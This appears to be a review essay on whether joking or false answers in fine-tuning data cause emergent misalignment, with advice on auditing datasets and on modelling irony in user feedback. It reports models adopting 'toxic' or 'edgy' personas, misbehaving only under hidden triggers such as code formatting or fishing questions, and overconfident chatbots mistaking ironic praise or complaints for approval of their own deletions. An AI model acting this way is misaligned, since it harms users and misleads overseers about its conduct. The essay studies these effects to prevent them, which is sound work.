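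To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. The researchers measured about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model started to misbehave. They also weakened the features in the misaligned copies to see whether those misbehaved less.

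Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Three others directly concerned sarcasm or satire: sarcastic bad advice, sarcasm in reported speech, and sarcasm in fiction. Three more were loosely related, covering ironic lists of what not to do, comic understatement and scathing reviews. In records of real chats, the three sarcasm features were most active when users had told a chatbot to be sarcastic.

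Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on interpreting features. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with rewards for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona".

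Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. The models trained on subtly wrong advice were slightly more misaligned. This is roughly what the invented example would lead us to expect, but the researchers graded satirical answers as incoherent and replaced incoherent answers with new ones before calculating the misalignment score. If some of the satirical answers would otherwise have counted as malicious, replacing them lowered the score of the models trained on obviously wrong advice.

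The training data in this study were wrong advice, not jokes, so the study shows a link between learning to give wrong advice and features associated with sarcastic characters. It doesn't show that jokes make a model harmful. The link may even reflect the content of the web more than any effect of joking. If much of the terrible advice online is sarcastic, a feature that helps predict terrible advice will look like a sarcasm feature to anyone examining it.

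### The same features in other models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four smaller models with public weights. One feature, in Google's Gemma 2, responds to exaggerated praise or pretended agreement that mocks something, a description that fits "Great job, you deleted my files". It was among the five features that rose most after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. Strengthening it in an aligned copy of the model made about 10% of the answers misaligned. Weakening it in the copy trained on bad medical advice cut the misaligned share from 27.5% to 13.8%. Strengthening sarcasm or parody features in the other three models produced misaligned answers 9% to 11% of the time.

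This makes the link harder to dismiss as a quirk of GPT-4o. But Vetter and colleagues prioritised sarcastic-sounding features for testing because earlier work had pointed to them. A feature for harmful personas in Gemma 3 had a stronger effect than sarcasm, producing misaligned answers 62% of the time. Forcing one feature to be unusually active is also a much cruder intervention than training on a few jokes.

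The same study gives some reason to worry less about jokes that people wrote. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated three of the harmful features, and paired 1,000 documents per feature with suitable questions. Fine-tuning on these documents, after light cleaning, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, and the model remained mostly coherent. Wang and colleagues found less than 1% misalignment after training GPT-4o on wrong answers and faulty code written by people, excluding models that had become incoherent.

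Perhaps a web document doesn't look enough like a chatbot's answer for the model to treat it as an example of its own character. Or model-written text may have properties that make it more effective as training data. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, and none of the three features they used for this test concerned sarcasm. If a developer asks a model to write amusing example answers, these may not be as harmless as jokes copied from a forum.

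### Answers the model doesn't believe

Bad medical advice is dangerous, so a model might reasonably take it as a sign of bad intent, but most jokes aren't dangerous. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested false but harmless answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They repeatedly asked a model to make its wrong answers more wrong, then sorted the results into five levels. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer at the lowest level was Madrid, one at the middle level was London, and one at the highest level was that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

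They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to more than 60% at the highest. In all four fields, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. Training on correct answers to the same questions didn't have this effect.

The trained models gave false answers when they wrote freely, but given a choice between a true and a false answer, they still assigned more probability to the true one. They therefore hadn't simply learned the false answers as facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency between what the models write and which answer they rate as more probable causes the misalignment.

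For unmarked jokes, this is the most worrying result so far. Someone who says that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico is almost certainly joking, and the model presumably finds the claim as unbelievable as a person would. But the answers in the experiment had none of the signals that usually mark a joke. The researchers instructed the model to sound confident and never hint that anything was wrong, and they screened the trivia answers for such hints. The very wrong answers in mathematics weren't funny either. One got both numbers from the problem wrong and then used a third number in the calculation. A model trained on these answers might infer a character who lies or talks nonsense, whereas recognisably comic answers might lead it to infer a joker.

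The results also seem to conflict with those from OpenAI, where subtle errors were slightly worse than obvious ones. This may be partly because subtle medical errors can hurt people, unlike subtle errors about the Eiffel Tower. The grading may also contribute. For some of their questions, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used Betley and colleagues' method, which scores answers for alignment and coherence but has no category for satire, so a model that had adopted a deadpan comic persona could be scored as malicious. Regrading the answers with a category for jokes would show how much this matters.

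In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. In one, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false, then trained on its answers with the instruction removed. In the other, the instruction described a world where the false version was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the trained models came to believe the claim. This supports the idea that disbelief contributes to misalignment, though the two sets of answers also differed in wording. The second method isn't much of a remedy for jokes, because the model would behave better but believe false claims.

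Safety filters would catch very little of this data. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false answers about these events, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Answers may not have to be false to make a model behave badly elsewhere. In an informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 200 crude but harmless answers about excrement. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending that somebody mix household cleaning products. Training on ordinary answers to the same questions had less effect. However, the crude answers were also much less like what the model would normally write, so training on them changed it more. The scoring was also done by an automated grader. The experiment is a reason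 to test odd data, but it isn't evidence that crude humour makes chatbots harmful.

### A joke that suits one setting

Some joking answers are what the user asked for. A comedy app might answer the question "What's the quickest way to lose ten pounds?" with "Leave your wallet on the bus." There is nothing wrong with writing this, but a British user with a health problem could ask the same question sincerely.

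In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spillover without jokes. They trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which a behaviour was appropriate, then asked questions where the same behaviour would be wrong. For instance, selecting by sex is sensible when breeding animals but not when choosing staff. Training raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women from between 0.6% and 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. Training on advice to keep or share research data raised the misaligned share of answers about app users' privacy from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%.

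Unlike emergent misalignment, this damage was narrow. The models still did well on general tests of bad behaviour, and no more than 2% of their answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned. The behaviour spread to some questions and not others, apparently because of how the models represented them internally. Their internal activity was similar for the farming and employment questions, so training that changed the response to one also changed the response to the other. Rewording the test questions about privacy reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

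Bakman and colleagues also found the problem in Dolly, an existing fine-tuning dataset. They selected 391 examples that compare options, such as a question about which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing than models trained on 391 random examples to say which groups of job applicants an employer should avoid.

If jokes behave the same way, the wallet joke could mostly harm the model's answers to sincere questions about losing weight, and a general safety test wouldn't detect it. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding 50 good examples about user privacy brought the models back to roughly where they had started. The equivalent for the comedy app would be sincere answers to questions that resemble its jokes, though it is hard to guess which questions those are.

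### Learning to joke without learning to harm

A model fine-tuned on jokes can pick up a joking manner and little else. In one test for *HumorGen* (2026), a project on generating jokes, researchers fine-tuned a model on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli. The model started turning headlines into lines like "Why did the nonalcoholic spirit decide to join the gym?", and its jokes got worse. The researchers attribute this to the difference between jokes written to be performed and jokes written to be read. The sample outputs are merely corny, though the test measured humour and not misconduct.

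In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave models a sarcastic character on purpose. They wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character, had a larger model answer questions in that role, and trained smaller models to prefer those answers to their own. The smaller models then produced further training text by describing themselves and talking to copies of themselves. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic version of Llama 3.1 8B teased the user about wanting to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and recommended legal supplements. It didn't help the user buy steroids, and neither did the other versions the researchers show.

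That is a single example, but it suggests that a model can learn sarcasm without learning bad intent. The training data included many answers that a sarcastic helper would give and a saboteur wouldn't. A stray joke in a developer's data doesn't help rule out the saboteur, so a developer who wants a funny chatbot should include examples where the joker has to be helpful, honest or serious.

### Adding good examples afterwards

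A developer who finds the jokes only after training could try further fine-tuning on good data. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. The same number of correct health answers worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviour was still slightly more common after several hundred examples than it had been before the insecure-code training.

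*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such repairs can hide a problem without removing it. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding examples. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mix containing 20% insecure code behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when told to format its answer like code.

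The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. By analogy, a model trained on a few joking answers about folders might answer normally until a user mentions files. The effect of harmless jokes could be much smaller, though, because the bad recipes were poisonous.

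These findings also suggest that labelling the jokes may not fully solve the problem. A developer could put an instruction such as "Give a funny, false answer" before each joking example, so that the model learns to answer that way only on request. This resembles inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that makes bad behaviour in the training data seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tried it with several kinds of data, including a set of obviously false trivia answers. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but the instruction could then trigger misalignment, as could harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. If the same thing happened with jokes, "Give a serious, true answer" could occasionally make the model answer like a comedian.

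Labelling the jokes is still better than leaving them unmarked, because it did protect ordinary conversations. The remaining problem was smaller when the model being trained had written the answers itself, or when the answers included reasoning.

### Joking questions with sincere answers

The problems described so far come from joking answers. A joke in the question can still be useful training data if somebody answers it properly.

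Ruozhiba is a Chinese forum for puns, absurd reasoning and questions with hidden traps. A similar question in English might be "My doctor said to take these tablets on an empty stomach. How do I stop them rolling off?" For *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Chinese fine-tuning data, the researchers took the titles of the forum's 500 most popular threads and removed those that were toxic or weren't usable questions. People identified the trap in each remaining question and prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly. This left 240 examples.

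The researchers then fine-tuned models on each source separately and had GPT-4o grade them on ten kinds of task. Qwen2-7B averaged 83.5 after training on Ruozhiba, compared with 72.8 for the next-best source, 68.7 for the full collection of about 45,000 examples, and 53.7 without any of this training. Ruozhiba was also the best single source for LLaMA-2-13B, with a score of 42.7. A third model, Yi-6B, scored 81.3 on a safety test after training on Ruozhiba, its highest score from any single source.

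Liang and colleagues credit the jokes, which they think exercise a model's reasoning and grasp of language. That may be right, but GPT-4 wrote the Ruozhiba answers, whereas many answers from other sources came from people on websites, so GPT-4o may simply have preferred answers that sounded like GPT-4. The small size of the set may also have helped. Several larger sources made Qwen2-7B worse than before training, and 240 examples had less opportunity to do that. Training on GPT-4's answers to 240 ordinary questions would separate these explanations. The tests didn't measure whether the models became better at recognising jokes, but the result does show that training on absurd questions needn't make a model absurd or unsafe.

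The way developers calculate the training error helps explain why. They commonly count only the words of the answer, as Vetter and colleagues did. If the answer consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the error is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The question $q$ appears in the formula only as context for the answer. Training therefore makes the model more likely to explain that "on an empty stomach" means before eating when someone asks how to stop tablets rolling off their stomach, but no more likely to ask such a question itself. If the example answer were "Lie very still", the same training would teach the model to say that to a patient.

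### Auditing a fine-tuning set

An audit should therefore record where each joke is as well as whether there is one.

| Question | Answer | What the model may learn | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | Sincere | To find the real point of a joking question | Keep, after checking that the answer isn't itself a literal error |
| Joking | Joking | To join in | Keep if the product should be funny, and add sincere counterparts |
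| Sincere, asks for a joke | Joking | To be funny on request | Keep, with the request attached |
| Sincere | Joking | To give people false or useless answers | Rewrite or remove |

The developer can have a strong model sort the examples into these rows, giving it the whole conversation and any instructions that came with it. People should then read everything in the last row, since many of the flagged answers will be sincere. They should also read a random sample of the rest. If they find no jokes in $n$ randomly chosen examples, the true share $p$ could still plausibly be as high as the value for which

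$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly } p = \frac{3}{n}$$

If someone reads 300 examples from a set of 6,000 and finds no jokes, the set could still contain up to about 60. It is unknown whether 60 would matter. In OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were wrong, but the toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5%, or 300 examples.

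A second search can look for answers that conflict with what the model has learned. Before any fine-tuning, the developer can calculate the error $L$ per token for each example answer and for a sincere answer to the same question. Somebody should read any example answer whose error is much higher than the sincere answer's. This search will also turn up slang, unusual formatting and true facts that the model hasn't learned, so its results should be used to decide what to read first, not to delete answers automatically.

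Rewriting a joking answer sincerely is usually better than deleting it, because the question may be a good one. If the developer wants to keep the joke, the example should include the request or setting that made it appropriate. The fine-tuning set should also contain sincere answers to similar questions. For the wallet joke, that means real advice to people who want to lose weight, including some who ask in the same words.

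Then the developer should train two trial models, one on the original data and one on a copy with sincere answers in place of the suspect jokes. Everything else should be the same, including the number of examples. If only the first model misbehaves, the jokes are probably the cause. Repeating both runs with different random seeds makes it less likely that the developer will mistake a chance difference for an effect of the jokes.

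The test questions should include general ones about money, health and power, like those in the emergent-misalignment studies, and others that share a subject, format or instruction with the jokes. The graders should record separately whether an answer is a joke, a false statement or harmful advice, because an answer can be more than one of these. To check whether the model has learned a joke as fact, the developer can ask a plain question about what the joke claims and offer a true and a false answer to choose from.

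If the first model misbehaves, the developer should correct the joking examples and retrain from the version saved before it was trained on them. Training the misbehaving model further on good examples takes less work and may be enough to fix a harmless joking manner, but the developer would then need to test it again with prompts that resemble the original jokes.

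## Inferring what a person wants when they may be joking

Someone auditing a fine-tuning set can reread a joke and ask a colleague about it, but a system that learns directly from its users has to estimate what the person wanted using only the remark and the information it has about the situation. Cognitive scientists model how listeners make such estimates with Rational Speech Acts, which expresses Grice's account of conversation mathematically.

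### A listener who reasons about the speaker

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a game. There are three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words mean and nothing about why people choose them. If $u$ is the word and $s$ is the object, this listener's belief is

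$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,T(u,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely the object was beforehand, $T(u,s)$ is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't, and $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. "Blue" leaves the blue square and the blue circle at 50% each. "Circle" leaves only the blue circle.

The speaker chooses words for their effect on the literal listener:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

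Here $C(u)$ is the effort of saying the word $u$, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best word. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and every word takes the same effort. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third, because "circle" is twice as likely to lead the listener to the right object. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" and "square" equally often.

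Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the speaker's reason for choosing it:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

When this listener hears "blue", it assigns a 60% probability to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

In this form, the model can't interpret remarks as ironic. If the words are false of some situation, the literal listener gives that situation a probability of zero, so the speaker never uses those words for it and the pragmatic listener rules it out too. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. When somebody says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the pragmatic listener concludes that the weather is amazing. After the folder remark, it would conclude that the chatbot had done a great job.

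### Conveying a feeling instead of a fact

People also say false things to convey how they feel. Scontras and colleagues describe an earlier model of exaggeration in which somebody claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee. A literal listener would believe the price and infer that the speaker was upset about it. If the speaker only wanted to convey annoyance, the remark has worked, even though the listener is wrong about the price. A pragmatic listener knows that coffee never costs a million dollars, and so infers that the speaker was expressing a feeling and that the real price was more likely \$7 than \$3.

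Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, extended this model to irony. The speaker now has a topic $q$, which may be the state of the world $s$ or some part of the speaker's feeling $A$. A remark is useful if it leads the literal listener to the right answer on that topic:

$$U(u \mid s, A, q) = \log \sum_{(s',A')\,:\,q(s',A') = q(s,A)} L_0(s', A' \mid u)$$

The sum includes every combination of state and feeling that gives the right answer on the topic, however wrong it is about everything else. The speaker prefers remarks with higher usefulness, as before. The pragmatic listener doesn't know the topic, so it considers each one in proportion to its probability:

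$$L_1(s, A \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(A \mid s) \sum_q P(q)\,S_1(u \mid s, A, q)$$

Kao and Goodman first treated the speaker's feeling as only positive or negative. This let the listener recognise exaggeration but not irony. On a bad day, the listener took "The weather is terrible" to mean that the weather was merely bad. On a beautiful day, the listener still concluded that the weather was terrible, because a delighted speaker would have had no reason to use a word that conveyed both the wrong weather and the wrong feeling.

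They then added the strength of the feeling, which psychologists call arousal. "Terrible" and "amazing" both suggest strong feelings, so "terrible" conveys something true on a beautiful day, and the listener can tell from the sky that the feeling is a good one. With this addition, the model gave much more probability to the ironic reading. It still interpreted "The weather is ok" literally on the same beautiful day, so the choice of words still affected its interpretation. In the folder remark, "great job" would convey that the user feels strongly, and the listener could tell from the empty folder that the feeling is negative.

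To test the model, Kao and Goodman had 49 people rate the weather in nine pictures and the feelings it would cause. Another 59 people saw the pictures with remarks and judged what the speaker thought and felt. The model's estimates of whether the feeling was positive or negative correlated at 0.96 with people's judgements, compared with 0.79 for a version without arousal and 0.45 for a model that took every remark literally. Kao and Goodman had tuned three of the model's settings on these same judgements, so the 0.96 is slightly inflated.

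A version that ignored the remark and used only the picture reached 0.84, so most of what people inferred about the speaker's feeling was available from the picture. A chatbot often can't see the speaker's situation, and it may not know whether the folder held old downloads or a thesis.

Kao and Goodman acknowledge that the model doesn't capture echoing or pretence, the ideas behind the two main rivals to Grice's account. It also seems to fit dry irony poorly, since a flat "That went well" suggests no strong feeling whether it is read literally or ironically.

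Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues avoid the question of why somebody is being ironic. They add a hidden strategy $r$, which is either literal or ironic, and average over it:

$$P(m \mid c, u) = \sum_r P(m \mid c, u, r)\,P(r \mid c, u)$$

where $m$ is the intended meaning and $c$ is the context. They then had a small language model, Mistral-7B, supply the probabilities for 25 ironic remarks and 25 sincere ones. By itself, Mistral gave the right meaning a probability of 0.48 on the ironic remarks and 0.95 on the sincere ones. The best version of the new method reached about 0.93 on the ironic remarks but fell to 0.77 on the sincere ones, because Mistral gave sincere remarks only a 55% chance of being sincere.

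The average improved because half the remarks were ironic. On these figures, the method would have done more harm than good if fewer than roughly 30% had been ironic. The best version also left out reasoning about the speaker's choice of words. When the researchers included that step, most of the benefit came from Mistral's prior guess about what a person in that situation would want to say.

### Is the user pleased?

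A simplified calculation shows how much depends on such prior guesses. Suppose that only 5% of people would be pleased with a deletion like the one in the folder example. A pleased user writes "great job" with probability 0.6, and a displeased user writes it ironically with probability 0.15. These numbers are invented. The chance that somebody who writes "great job" is pleased is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.03}{0.1725} \approx 0.17$$

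Out of 10,000 users whose folders the chatbot has emptied, 300 write "great job" and mean it, and 1,425 write it ironically.

Suppose a second reader thinks displeased people write "great job" only 1% of the time. This reader expects 95 ironic compliments instead of 1,425, and puts the chance that the user is pleased at 0.76. The two readers disagree only about how often displeased people are sarcastic, since they agree about what the words mean and how few people want their files deleted.

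Even for a reader who expects plenty of irony, "great job" is evidence that the user is pleased, because it raises the probability from 5% to 17%. Among users who write something else, only 2.4% are pleased. The reader concludes that the user is annoyed because of what they already knew about the deleted files. A system that took ironic praise to mean its opposite would probably get the right answer here, but it would be wrong to count the words themselves as evidence of annoyance.

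A developer can't find the rate of ironic praise by counting messages. In the example, about 17% of users write "great job" after a deletion, and 83% of that praise is ironic. About 17% would also write it if 28% of users were pleased and displeased users were ironic only 1% of the time, but then only 4% of the praise would be ironic. A larger log of the same messages wouldn't help, so the developer needs other evidence, such as asking a sample of users whether they wanted the files.

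### When the chatbot misjudges its own work

The starting figure of 5% also needs a source. If the chatbot supplies it, the figure is the chatbot's own estimate of how well it did. The table gives the probability that a user who writes "great job" is pleased, for different starting estimates.

| Estimate before reading the remark | If displeased users write it 15% of the time | If they write it 1% of the time |
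|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99% |

Even with a perfectly accurate estimate of how sarcastic people are, a chatbot will take the praise as sincere if its initial probability that the user is pleased is above 20%. That probability may well be higher, because the chatbot presumably emptied the folder on the assumption that the user wanted it empty. If it interprets the praise using the same assumption, the praise will seem to confirm it.

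An overconfident chatbot can also mistake a real complaint for a joke. Suppose that a displeased user writes "You've ruined my afternoon" with probability 0.3, and that a pleased one writes it as a joke with probability 0.02. A chatbot that was 5% sure beforehand that it had pleased the user would put the probability of a joke below 0.5%, but one that was 95% sure would put it at 56% and dismiss the complaint. A chatbot that took everything literally couldn't make this mistake, so teaching an overconfident one about jokes gives it a new way to ignore criticism.

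Language models tend to overrate their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) used longer command-line tasks and found gaps between predicted and actual success ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. Suppose a chatbot's work pleases half its users, but the chatbot believes it pleases 80%. With the 15% rate of ironic praise, it would estimate a 6% chance that "great job" is ironic, when the true chance is 20%.

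The comparison is loose because passing a program's tests isn't the same as pleasing a user, and because these models made their estimates before starting, while a chatbot reading a reply can look at what it did. But asking a second copy of the model to judge the result may not be enough. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence even when the estimate comes from a copy that can have different instructions or information, including the proposed solution. It would be safer to base the starting estimate on similar cases in which users said plainly whether they were happy.

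### From one remark to a general goal

Developers usually want a system to learn something more general from a remark, such as that this user doesn't want files deleted without a warning. Researchers often represent what a person wants as a reward function $r$, which gives each possible behaviour a score.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way of learning $r$ from almost anything a person does. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, even if nobody listed the options. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, and people are more likely to choose options that lead to better behaviour:

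$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses well. With two responses to compare and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For instructions, Jeon and colleagues note that the approach is equivalent to Rational Speech Acts. A robot told not to go into the water shouldn't simply stand still, because somebody who wanted that would have said so.

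A person giving feedback also makes a choice, between praise and punishment. People tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so praise counts as choosing what the robot did, and punishment as choosing what the person had expected it to do. If the result was better than expected by an amount $d$, the person gives praise with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$.

This formula handles irony badly. It treats praise for a bad result as a slip, which becomes rarer as the result gets worse. With $\beta = 1$, a result one point below expectations gets praise 27% of the time, and a result four points below gets it less than 2% of the time. A system using the formula would therefore treat "great job" as strong evidence that nothing terrible had happened. But ironic praise may well become more common as results get worse, because people are more likely to be sarcastic about a lost folder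 than a misnamed file. A developer could add ironic praise to the options, with its own grounding, but would have to know how often people choose it. Jeon and colleagues warn that it is easy to get an unstated set of options wrong, and that a robot with a mistaken model of people could infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built a system that learned from ordinary chat messages. In their game, a learner collected coloured shapes worth between -10 and 10 points, and a teacher who could see the values commented after each round. The system used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds, and applied the score to whatever the message was about. The message "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, and because it was general praise, the system raised its estimate of the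 value of the features of everything the learner had just collected.

A general "great job" meant ironically would probably score about as high as a sincere one, and the system would conclude that the teacher liked the objects that had just lost them points. If the feedback were about deleted files instead of shapes, the system would learn that the user likes deletions. General praise or criticism appeared in 63% of the rounds between human pairs.

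Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" version, which earned 43% of the possible points with live teachers, compared with 35% for the literal version and 44% for human learners. It added only two rules, which were to treat a bare mention such as "pink circles" as a recommendation and to assume that anything the teacher didn't mention was worth less. Neither rule would catch sarcasm. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) likewise uses what people say in one situation to infer what they would want in others, which is useful if the inference is right but otherwise repeats the mistake in new situations.

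### The case for taking people literally

A richer model of the person gives a system more ways to be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that a literal reading is often safer. They consider a robot that learns by watching a person, who may be literal and simply do what is best, or pedagogic and choose actions that will teach the robot something.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and sees somebody take the pavement. If walking on the grass were allowed, a literal person would pick either route at random. If the robot starts from even odds and assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden. If walking on the grass were allowed, a teacher would have done so to show this, so a robot that assumes the person is a teacher becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.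 That conclusion is much too strong if the person was only walking to work.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the reverse one. Let $H_0$ be the literal person and $H_1$ the teacher, let $R_0$ be the robot that assumes a literal person and $R_1$ the robot that assumes a teacher, and let $U$ be the payoff, which the person and the robot share. The proof ranks the four possible pairings in three steps:

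- $R_1$ is the best possible reply to a teacher, so $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
- A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, so $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
- $R_0$ is the best possible reply to a literal person, so $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

A literal robot paired with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher but is paired with a literal person. The theorem holds for any task, provided that the person and the robot want the same outcome, that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and that a literal robot does no worse with a teacher than with a literal person. The person can be irrational in other ways. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be zero.

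They checked the result against an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules for a robot to infer. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would see their moves, and they received the learner's points as a bonus.

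As the theorem predicts, the teacher-assuming robot did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better when both robots watched the teaching group, though that difference could easily be chance. The teacher-assuming robot had done better with simulated teachers. Real teachers evidently didn't behave like the teaching model, and only 70% of them fitted it better than the literal model. When that mixture was simulated, the teacher-assuming robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

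Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help, because a model that better predicts what people do can be worse at inferring what they want. In a small example with nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but assigns the true goals a probability of 12.5%, compared with the other model's 14.8%. Similarly, a language model could predict perfectly how often people write "great job" after a deletion and still be wrong about how many of them are pleased.

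Watching people for longer can't remove all uncertainty about them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what they like. If the observer knows only that the person's choices become nearly optimal on average, it can learn to match the best choice, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values each alternative.

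### Whether the theorem covers irony

The theorem compares a literal person with one who teaches, and the second step of its proof fails when the person is being ironic. Teaching doesn't make the outcome worse with a literal robot, but saying the opposite of what one means usually does. With a literal chatbot, a sarcastic user gets more deletions than one who complains plainly. Without the second step, the theorem no longer shows which mistake is worse.

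With the earlier numbers, the order is reversed. Suppose again that 5% of users are pleased, and that the chatbot must decide whether each user who writes "great job" is pleased. A literal chatbot always decides yes. A chatbot that expects ironic praise 15% of the time always decides no, because it estimates only a 17% chance that the user is pleased. The table shows how often each chatbot is wrong, as a share of all users, assuming that both understand every other message correctly.

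| | Displeased users write "great job" 1% of the time | Displeased users write it 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Literal chatbot | 1% | 14% |
| Chatbot that expects irony | 3% | 3% |

Taking sarcastic people literally lowers the score by eleven percentage points here, compared with two for expecting irony from sincere people. If the developer trains on these decisions, each error becomes a wrong label.

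The result depends on hardly anybody wanting the deletion. If 90% of users were pleased, even the chatbot that expects irony would take "great job" as sincere, and it would be right 97% of the time. A literal reading of praise is therefore a good default after a task that clearly went well, but a bad one after an obvious failure. The choice is difficult when the chatbot can't tell whether the task went well.

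Milli and Dragan's practical warning holds up better than their theorem. Mistral's loss of accuracy on sincere remarks is the kind of harm they meant, and nobody knows how often users respond to a deletion with ironic praise. They also suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of people. Users who learn that a chatbot takes them literally might start speaking plainly, and then the missing step of the proof would hold again. But users who don't know that the chatbot is learning from the conversation have little reason to change, and people tend to overestimate how obvious their sarcasm is in writing.

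A system can also try to work out what kind of person it is dealing with. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with 2,772 pieces of advice that 99 people gave imaginary tourists on picking mushrooms. Advice for a single patch tends to be an instruction to take a particular mushroom, while advice for several patches tends to describe which features are good or bad. A literal listener scored an average of 0.79 points on later choices. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of patches scored 0.83 or 0.91, and one that inferred the number along with the speaker's goals scored 0.94.

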